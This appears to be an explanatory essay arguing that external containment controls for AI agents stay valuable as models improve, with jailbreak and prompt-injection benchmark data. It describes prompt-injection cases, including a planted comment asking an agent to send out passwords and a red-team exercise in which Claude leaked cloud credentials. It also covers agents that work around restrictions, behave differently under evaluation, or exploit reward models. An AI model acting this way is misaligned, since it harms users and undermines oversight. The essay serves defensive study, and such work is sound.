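# Non-learned containment controls for AI and their value as models improve

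## The bitter lesson and two kinds of AI safeguard

Containment controls are limits on what an AI system can reach or do. A person writes the rules, and the operating system or other ordinary software enforces them from outside the model. An engineer might prevent a system from opening certain folders, or from deleting anything until a person clicks "yes". These limits don't rely on training or on the model's own judgement.

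These controls matter most for agents, which are models that act through tools to do things such as run code, read files or send requests. An agent with a database password can delete the data, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give someone bad advice about it.

Developers also make AI systems safer with trained safeguards, which are protections learned from data. The model itself can learn to behave safely, for example by refusing to write a threatening letter. Developers can also train a classifier, a separate model that checks the first model's inputs or actions and flags the bad ones.

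Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a post from May 2026, distinguishes between the two kinds of safeguard. Training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. The post also splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could cause. An agent's "blast radius" is the most damage it could do with the access it has, and containment is meant to cap it. According to the post, better training has steadily made failures less likely, but the blast radius keeps growing as people give agents more access and the agents become more skilled.

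Models improve every few months, so it is fair to ask which of these protections will still be worth having in a few years. One way to frame the question uses terms from "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay on a different subject.

### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant learning and search, which means working through huge numbers of possibilities. Both beat building what people already know about a problem into the system.

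Sutton's explanation is mostly that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to work as though the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, adding human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others.

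Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game's special structure into their programs. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 used massive, deep search, with special hardware and software to make it fast. The researchers who had relied on human knowledge, whom Sutton calls poor losers, complained that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress levels off, and eventually an approach that scales up search and learning overtakes it.

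Sutton's essay is about building capable systems and does not discuss security. In each of his examples, one method of making a machine good at a task loses to another method for the same task. A safeguard is meant to prevent something instead, so its future can't be predicted from the history of chess programs alone.

It isn't even obvious which kind of safeguard the bitter lesson would favor. At first it seems to count against containment, because a list of websites that an agent may visit is written by hand, whereas trained safeguards come from learning, the method Sutton recommends. The contrary claim is that hand-written limits last while trained safeguards become outdated. To judge between these views, it helps to see what each kind of safeguard does during a task.

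### One coding task, from request to effect

In its guide for developers who build agents, Anthropic follows one request from start to finish: "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code behaves as it should.

A conventional program, which engineers often call the harness, sits between the user and the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's design is much the same. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model returns text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again.

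In Anthropic's example, the model first requests a command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. After receiving both, it requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests now pass. Finally, the model reports the fix in a message with no tool request, and the loop stops.

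*From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026), an account of OpenAI's tools, explains that a model can only propose a tool call and cannot execute it. So there is always a gap between the request and any effect on the computer, and much of containment happens there.

Trained safeguards have much of their effect before a command exists. In the case of the first command, which runs the tests, training had already shaped what the model would propose and whether it would propose anything. If a user asks for help breaking into a stranger's account, a well-trained model should refuse, which leaves the harness with nothing to run. Written instructions to the model, such as "never touch the billing folder", also count as trained safeguards, because they work only as far as the model has learned to follow instructions.

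Containment begins when the request reaches the harness. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compares the command with rules that the user or the user's employer has set. A rule may allow the command, hold it until the user has seen and approved it, or block it. If the command is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Anthropic states that instructions in the prompt affect what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

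A command that gets through can still be restricted while it runs. In the setup from Anthropic's *Sandboxing* guide, the operating system blocks writes outside the project folder unless the user has granted them. The block covers the command and any program it starts. The developer can also cap the number of passes through the loop, and a cap of two would have ended this job before the edit.

A classifier can do the same job as a permission rule, but it is still a trained safeguard. In Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. It runs outside the main model, but its verdicts come from training, and it will misjudge some commands. A hand-written rule can also fail, if its author forgot a case or the software around it has a bug, but it has no learned judgement for an attacker to manipulate.

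Attackers often use prompt injection and jailbreaks to manipulate models. Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction, against its user's interests. In the example above, a stranger could plant a comment in the test file telling the agent to send the developer's passwords to a website. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker is often the user, who may, for instance, present a forbidden request as fiction.

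Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, has complained that people confuse it with jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. A jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection targets an application built on top of the model and requires trusted and untrusted text to end up in the same prompt. A trained safeguard can stop the planted comment only if the model or a classifier recognises it as an attack. A block on outgoing connections would stop the passwords from leaving whether or not anything had recognised the attack.

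### The five controls

Containment for agents consists of five controls, which products usually combine. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can access. A permission system determines which tools, commands and data the agent may use, ideally following the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. Network isolation restricts egress, the data or connections leaving an environment, often with an allowlist that blocks every destination not on it. Rate limits and budgets cap the number of steps an agent takes, the requests it makes or the money it spends. A human approval gate holds an action until a person approves it.

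The boundaries between the five controls are loose. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sorts the controls on Codex into just two layers: a sandbox mode for what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy for when it has to stop and ask. The sandbox includes network access, which is off by default. The approval gate differs from the other four controls because the software guarantees only that the question reaches a person, so the protection depends on whether that person is paying attention.

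### Displaced or defeated

A safeguard can lose its value by becoming unnecessary or insufficient. A better model displaces a safeguard by doing the same job without it, while a more capable model or attacker defeats a safeguard by getting past it.

Prompts provide the clearest record of displacement, although they were aids to accuracy, not protections against harm. In 2022, language models were poor at multi-step arithmetic problems. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) found that sufficiently large models did better if the prompt included a few examples with the intermediate steps written out. But the user had to write a new prompt for each new kind of reasoning task, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

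Part of that work became unnecessary within the year. Kojima and colleagues found that one generic sentence asking the model to think step by step helped on many benchmarks, though often less than a prompt written for the task. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports the most striking result, a rise in a GPT-3 model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on a test of multi-step arithmetic. It also reports that the phrase helped less with the more advanced GPT-4.

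Then developers began to train models to reason at length before they answer. Asking for step-by-step thinking had once more than quadrupled a test score, but in *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI tells users of these newer models that it is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder performance. Anthropic similarly advises in *Prompting best practices* that a general request to think thoroughly often produces better reasoning than a step-by-step plan written by a person. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also recommends deleting old instructions to double-check the work, because the model checks itself well enough without them and leaving them in adds cost and delay.

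In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, a blog post from October 2025, the programmer Atharva Raykar applies Sutton's lesson directly to AI agents. Raykar argues that developers who write out roles, workflows and step-by-step logic for their agents are repeating the chess researchers' mistake. One piece of evidence is that the standing instructions for OpenAI's Codex shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when a new model arrived. Raykar advises developers to build such things where a model still needs them, and to make them easy to remove. The post also lists work that better training will not take over, such as retrying failed operations and designing good interfaces. Security is not on the list, but the list does show that better models threaten hand-written software only when it does a job they are learning to do themselves.

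Once a model has displaced a safeguard, the owner can discard that safeguard and lose nothing. But when a safeguard is defeated, as when attackers find a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals, the danger remains and the developer needs a stronger safeguard or an additional one.

An improvement in a model can reduce one kind of risk and increase another. Anthropic's engineers write in their post on containment that weaker models make more mistakes because they misunderstand the situation. Stronger models make fewer, but they are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody had spelled out. As models improve, a check that catches clumsy errors may therefore become less useful while a check against clever workarounds comes under more strain.

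Anthropic warns in its prompting guide that Claude Opus 4.6, without guidance, may take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, and suggests instructing the model to ask first. A later model could displace this safeguard by asking without the instruction, and an attacker could also defeat it by planting a comment that persuades the model not to ask.

Suppose that, instead of the instruction, a sandbox stops the agent and every program it starts from deleting anything outside the project folder. Even if a model never deleted the wrong file, the case for keeping the sandbox is that it also covers failures nobody predicted. But a model that is good at finding software flaws might get out of it. As models improve, will they make limits of this kind unnecessary, defeat them, or do neither?

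## Why better models do not make external limits redundant

### Skill and authority

Better training changes what a model can do and tends to do, but not what anyone has authorised it to do, because that authority belongs to whoever owns the files, money or accounts. Similarly, a new accountant, however skilled, can't sign the company's cheques until a director adds her to the bank mandate.

Containment controls record people's decisions about what an AI agent may do. For example, an employer may decide that an agent can't open the payroll folder, and even a clever model can only guess at that decision. The rule therefore differs from a chess program's hand-written knowledge, which is an attempt at something a model could do more accurately.

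Even a very good model can guess wrongly about whether an action is permitted if it lacks information about who is asking and what they are entitled to. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six security agencies from five countries, gives an example. A company lets an agent write to files across its computers so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. Its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider isn't in the IT group that has the right to order this.

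A more skilful agent would delete the logs more reliably. A more cautious one might refuse, but only if it had information about who was in the IT group and what they could ask for, which an access rule already contains. The agencies conclude that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* similarly explains to business customers that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything it could do there.

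### The reference monitor

Computer security had a design for this problem before language models existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders away from the machine. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could run any program, which is close to the position of an AI agent that is following a planted instruction. The system therefore had to confine each program to the data and other programs that "an external authority" had authorised for its user.

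Anderson's solution was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what each user or program may do. Suppose an agent working for an analyst tries to change a salary file that the list allows it only to read. The monitor doesn't take reasons as input, so it blocks the change however good the agent's reason is and however persuasively the agent can argue for it.

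Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must always be invoked. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves, and someone has to verify them too.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can edit the table can grant itself anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

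Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial system of the time, showed how hard these requirements were to meet. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several teams of testers had also broken into it.

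Anderson considered such tests weak evidence of safety. Testers who break in have found a flaw, but a failed attempt doesn't show whether the system is secure. Trained safeguards have to rely on this kind of evidence. An engineer can make sure that a classifier sees every command and that the agent can't edit it, but nobody can work through its learned parameters to establish how it will judge every possible input. A short permission rule is much easier to check, but the operating system that enforces it is harder to check than the rule, and real operating systems have flaws.

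The reference monitor also relies on assumptions, including that the computer identifies each user correctly. If an agent runs under its owner's login, even a perfect monitor will let it do everything the owner is allowed to do.

### Likelihood times damage

Anthropic divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it does. This division makes it possible to estimate whether external limits are still worth the effort once a model is very reliable, a question that the point about authority does not settle.

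An imaginary company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year. An uncontained failure costs the company $10,000 on average, and containment caps the loss at $500, perhaps because the agent can ruin a working copy of a project but can't reach the customer database. Better training then cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Failures a year | Expected loss without containment | Expected loss with containment, at most |
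|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 1% failure rate | 1,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Better model, 0.1% failure rate | 100 | $1 million | $50,000 |

The expected loss is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the loss per failure. If training divides the failure rate by 10 and containment divides the loss per failure by 20, together they divide the expected loss by 200. The two reductions multiply because containment limits the loss from each failure that training didn't prevent.

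However, better training does reduce the value of containment if everything else stays the same. Containment saved at least $9.5 million a year with the older model and saves $950,000 with the better one. If the failure rate fell by another factor of 100, the saving would be $9,500, and the company might reasonably decide that the sandbox wasn't worth maintaining.

The cost of a failure rarely stays the same as models improve, because people give better models more to do. Suppose the company connects the better model to more of its systems, and an uncontained failure now costs $100,000. The expected loss without containment is back at $10 million, and capping the loss from each failure at $500 would remove nearly all of it. Expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how bad a single failure could be. If a company couldn't survive losing its customer database, a low failure rate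 is little protection, because a single deletion would ruin it.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the cap holds equally well for every failure. The failures that remain after better training may involve ingenious ways around the limits. If 5 of the better model's 100 failures got round the limits and each did the full $10,000 of damage, the expected loss with containment would be $97,500 instead of $50,000. That is still less than a tenth of the uncontained loss, but the benefit of containment shrinks quickly as the share of escapes rises.

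### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported external limits in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Engineers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the commands and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as commands.

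Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. A model uses all the text in its prompt to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions that turn up in a document, but the distinction is not built into the technology. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as the database attack. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that someone with fewer privileges than the model can trick it into using its own.

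Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools can do. David C wants designs to "focus more on deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", meaning fixed rules that constrain the system's actions, instead of just trying to keep malicious text away from the model. He likes a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no tools that the stranger couldn't be trusted with. He would still keep the model's own defences, and he recommends logging failed tool calls and using techniques that make injection harder. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

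The NCSC took a similar position in August 2026, after several incidents in which models did things nobody had authorised. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, its interim advice was not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model, and to run higher-risk agents in robust sandboxes with network connections denied by default where possible. It also warned that agents might find weaknesses in those controls. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the NCSC also suggested classifiers, so the agency sees a place for both learned and non-learned safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, also points companies that deploy agents towards deterministic controls such as sandboxes. Its position carries some weight because its members would gain the most from being able to say that training was enough.

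David C's argument depends on how current models work. If a model could really separate instructions from data, prompt injection would be a weaker reason for external limits. But the firewall logs would still be at risk, because the insider in that example gave the agent a genuine instruction.

### Trusted employees

Employers watch new staff closely and give trusted ones more freedom, and perhaps models should earn freedom in the same way. There is evidence that they already do, since Anthropic writes that in mid-2025 it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that a year later such access was routine.

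But the same company held back a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 because it judged the potential damage too great. In that case, the model's greater capability was the reason for caution, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that limits become unnecessary as models improve.

A trustworthy agent can also be deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that would send cloud credentials out of the company. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, neither the model nor a classifier had anything unusual to detect, and Anthropic's engineers say a human contractor would have done the same. They think only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the leak. Businesses similarly require two signatures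 on large payments, even from employees they trust.

It is also hard to know whether a model is fully trustworthy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation, which makes a clean test record less reassuring than an employee's years of service. Developers also disagree about how good a test record needs to be. Alderson, a technology blogger, disputes Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny's claim that the company had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice. On the benchmark Cherny cited, attackers given 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time against the best model. Alderson estimates that this is about one success in 500 attempts, which is not many for an attacker who can automate them. By his standard, a security patch for a known flaw has to work every time.

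The employee comparison does show that limits can change. Once the accountant has proved herself, the director can add her to the bank mandate, and a company can likewise give a reliable model more access. In both cases a person changes the limit, and other limits remain, so the accountant still can't sell the building. Limits can also make it easier to trust a model with more work. Anthropic provides a ready-made isolated environment so that Claude Code can work without someone approving each action.

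### The sweet lesson

Some AI safety researchers draw a different lesson from Sutton's argument. *The Sweet Lesson*, an essay on safety research, argues that if methods that use more computation win, safety methods should also improve with more computation. One example is deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so more thinking can make the answer safer. Another is debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer, deeper argument should give people more confidence that the assistants are being honest. An allowlist does not meet this standard because more computation does not improve it.

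A safeguard needs to improve along with models only if its job gets harder as they improve. Finding a backdoor in a long program is harder when a stronger model has hidden it, so the human or automated reviewer has to improve too. Checking whether a website is on a list of 12 does not get harder as models improve, so extra computation would not make the check any better.

The essay's argument is stronger for harm that an agent can do within its limits. An agent whose job is to email customers can send a fraudulent message to a permitted address through a permitted server. An access table can't distinguish that message from an honest one, so something has to read the message and judge it. A fixed limit also can't determine which websites a new task needs, and a better model may well draw up a better list. The sweet lesson is therefore a good reason to keep improving trained safeguards, but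 not a reason to remove the limits around them.

Scaling does not guarantee safety either. The argument in *The Sweet Lesson* depends on the methods being safe in the ideal limit of unlimited computation, which is hard to establish. A commenter on the essay gives the example of reward models, which are learned scorers that developers use to train other models. As training continues, the score keeps rising but the quality it should measure eventually falls, because the model being trained learns to exploit the scorer. Larger scorers narrow this gap, so the defender's extra computation helps, but it has to keep up with a model that is optimising against it.

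### CAPTCHAs

The CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website sets to keep out automated programs, is the hardest case to reconcile with the argument for containment. It is an external limit that ordinary software can generate and grade. The program trying to get in does not determine whether it passes, but machine learning systems still became able to solve the puzzles.

The inventors of the CAPTCHA foresaw that programs might eventually pass it. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues defined it as a test that most humans can pass and current computer programs can't. Yahoo! was using one of their designs, which asked visitors to read a distorted word, to stop programs from opening thousands of email accounts. The researchers noted that nobody could prove such a test secure, because the human brain passes it and might itself count as a program. They also acknowledged that many AI researchers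 expected machines to solve every hard AI problem eventually. They called CAPTCHAs a win-win, because either the test would keep programs out or whoever broke it would have solved a useful AI problem.

CAPTCHA designers could strengthen a weakening test by giving it more than once. A program that passes 10% of the time will pass twice in a row only 1% of the time. But repetition works only while humans pass more often than programs do. By von Ahn and colleagues' formula, the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap means about four times as many puzzles.

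The gap between humans and programs has more or less closed on Google's widely used reCAPTCHA. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of the image challenges, compared with 68–71% in earlier work, and found no significant difference between the number of challenges that humans and programs had to solve to pass. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) passed 92.6% of 500 live sessions using free models on an ordinary laptop. They also showed that someone with no technical skill could pass by giving an AI assistant plain-language instructions.

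Some types of CAPTCHA remained difficult for longer. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% but scored only 55.5% on a type that involved selecting icons in order. Results were also worse on cluttered pages and when the test checked how the model had reached its answer. Four of the five leading models scored 100% on text CAPTCHAs, the oldest type. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), specialised training raised a weak model's success rate from 39.3% to 84.2%.

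An external limit lasts as models improve only if it doesn't depend on the model lacking some skill. A CAPTCHA is outside the model, but it works only while machines are bad at a particular task, and they can learn to do that task. Placing a limit outside the model still helps, because engineers can then build a check that the model can't skip or edit.

One way to test a control is to ask whether it would still stop an arbitrarily skilled agent. A hand-written filter that blocks known attack phrases needs no training and can run outside the model, but it fails this test because, as David C warns, there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Keeping a password out of the sandbox passes, since nothing inside can leak it, no matter who is directing the agent.

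Other controls are harder to classify as dependent on AI's weaknesses or independent of them. The personhood credential, a proposed successor to the CAPTCHA, proves that its holder is a real person without revealing who. In one version described in *Personhood credentials* (2024), a state could offer one to anybody with a tax number. MIT Media Lab's *How personhood credentials could help prove you're a human online* explains that the scheme relies on AI being unable to break the best cryptography or pass as a person offline. Those are weaknesses too, but they will probably last longer than trouble with blurry letters, and cryptographers can use longer keys against a stronger attacker. A sandbox's rules don't depend on the agent being bad at anything, but the software that enforces them may have a flaw, in which case the sandbox holds only until an agent is good enough to find it.

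## How trained safeguards have fared as models improved

Even if external limits stay useful as models improve, trained safeguards might too. Governments, developers and security companies have spent several years attacking successive generations of models and publishing how often they succeeded, so there is now enough evidence to check whether trained safeguards become outdated.

### How the training works

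In refusal training, developers give a model harmful requests along with the responses they want, or let the model respond and reward the answers a grader approves. The model learns a general tendency rather than a list of forbidden questions, so it can refuse a harmful request nobody anticipated, but it can also refuse a harmless one. Anthropic tested its models on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 legitimate ones on sensitive subjects, such as checking a website for security holes. Claude Sonnet 5 refused the malicious requests 92% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.8. But it helped with the legitimate ones only 92% of the time, while Opus 4.8 almost always helped.

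AI developers train a model to resist prompt injection by hiding instructions in the documents and web pages it reads during practice tasks, then rewarding it for ignoring them and completing the user's task. In the earlier example of the failing tests, a model trained this way should treat the comment asking for the developer's passwords as text in a file and keep fixing the code. AI developers hope that practice against many known attacks will prepare a model for new ones.

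An input classifier checks what reaches the main model, an output classifier checks what the model produces, and either can stop the exchange. In many of its products, Anthropic also uses classifiers it calls probes to check the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The developer has to decide how suspicious something must look before a classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting catches more attacks but interrupts more innocent work. Anthropic widened the safety margin of its classifiers for Claude Fable 5.1 and was still working to reduce false alarms, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the release.

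### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by attacking them, often in partnership with the developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of this work. For every system they tested, the testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a range of malicious requests. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as equally capable models with no safeguards.

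By that measure every safeguard failed, but some took much more work to beat than others. AISI tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. With the older system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak. With the newer one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

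Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. Xander Davies of AISI said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders have made progress. He thinks developers are still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

AISI found much less progress in safeguarding open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can switch off any classifiers around it. The developer also can't fix a newly discovered jailbreak, because it doesn't control the copies people have downloaded.

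### Capability and robustness

Davies recalls that when he started, people thought smarter models might understand a situation well enough that nobody could trick them into giving harmful answers. That would have made much of the separate work on safeguards unnecessary.

AISI tested whether more capable models resist attacks better, using data from a 2025 competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and every model failed at least once in each category of attack, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. AISI compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a standard test of capability. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for slightly less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

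A later Gray Swan competition produced almost the same figure. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models with planted text. To win, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that worked, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its correlation with GPQA scores was −0.31 (R² of about 0.10), which could easily be chance with so few models (p = 0.3).

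These results don't show that more capable models are easier to attack, as we would expect if capability made trained safeguards obsolete. They also don't show that capability makes models safe without further work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than raw capability.

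Davies's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. The model's capability was the same in both cases, and Davies attributes the difference to the developer's investment in defending against biological misuse. The topic itself may also explain part of the difference, since AISI notes that a topic with few legitimate uses is easier to defend without annoying honest users.

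A safeguard can become outdated when the model it protects becomes more capable. If developers improve the model but not the classifier that monitors it, an attacker may be able to communicate with the model in ways the classifier can't interpret. The classifier may therefore need upgrading along with the model, even if nobody has found a flaw in it.

### Defences that looked nearly perfect

Poor testing can also make a safeguard look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time.

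The main difference was the attackers. The original tests generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not adapted to the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computation. They also held a competition with over 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario, including ones where all the fixed attacks had failed.

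These defences were defeated because they had been weak from the start, and exposing that weakness didn't require better models. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence in isolation, whereas commercial products often combine several.

AISI applies a different standard from Nasr and colleagues. AISI measures how much work an attack takes, so it counts a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours as progress. Nasr and colleagues ask whether the defence can be beaten at all, and they would not call it secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could beat it in a day. Seven hours of work may discourage someone acting on impulse, but it would not discourage a well-funded group, which could also reuse a universal jailbreak until the developer found and fixed it.

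### Injection rates from one model to the next

Developers publish many of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards are especially detailed on prompt injection. Early in 2026, VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included no equivalent of an outside test in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

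The 2025 competition became the basis for a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). In the original results, a single attempt succeeded 20–60% of the time, depending on the model, and almost every attack succeeded within ten attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on ART about a year later, roughly 0.1% of single attempts succeeded, and 5–6% of attacks succeeded within 100 attempts. Anthropic then stopped reporting ART results because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

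The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which replaced ART, grew out of a competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on several models. In July 2026, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the ART results, which come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so the similar rates for Opus 4.7 on ART (5–6%) and Opus 4.8 on IPI (5.5%) don't show that the two models are equally robust.

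On the same benchmark, the 15-attempt rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the next model. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included them, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Claude.

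Anthropic also uses attackers that refine their attacks as they go. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against four of its models, with each model reasoning before it acted.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, model alone | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% |
| Coding, with probes | 2.09% | 0.41% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, model alone | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% |
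| Computer use, with probes | 5.11% | 0.46% | 1.46% | 0.25% |
| Web browsing, model alone | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% |
| Web browsing, with auto mode | 0.08% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 was far more robust than Opus 4.8 on all three kinds of task, though some of the improvement in coding may reflect the test, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models. Robustness also didn't rise steadily with capability. Anthropic describes Mythos models as more capable than Sonnet 5, but browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Yet Anthropic had reported in June that Mythos 5 achieved the best result to date on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, so a single score can't represent a model's robustness in every setting.

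One trained safeguard can also improve while another gets worse. Resistance to injection improved again with Mythos 5.1, according to the commentary on its release. But Anthropic's policy experts read the model's conversations and found it somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to harmful requests that were given a respectable purpose, such as academic research.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker provides results from outside the big developers for the models on sale at the end of 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust to injection, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at the other extreme, with a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's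 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Google's position is a reversal, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest model to attack in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. When they tried a set of successful attacks on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, an early sign of improvement. A developer with a poor record can therefore catch up within a few model generations.

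### What repeated attempts do to a small number

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For Opus 4.7 on ART, *p* was about 0.001. With 100 attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, which is higher than the 5–6% that Anthropic measured. The formula also overestimates the success rate on other tests:

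| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, ART | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
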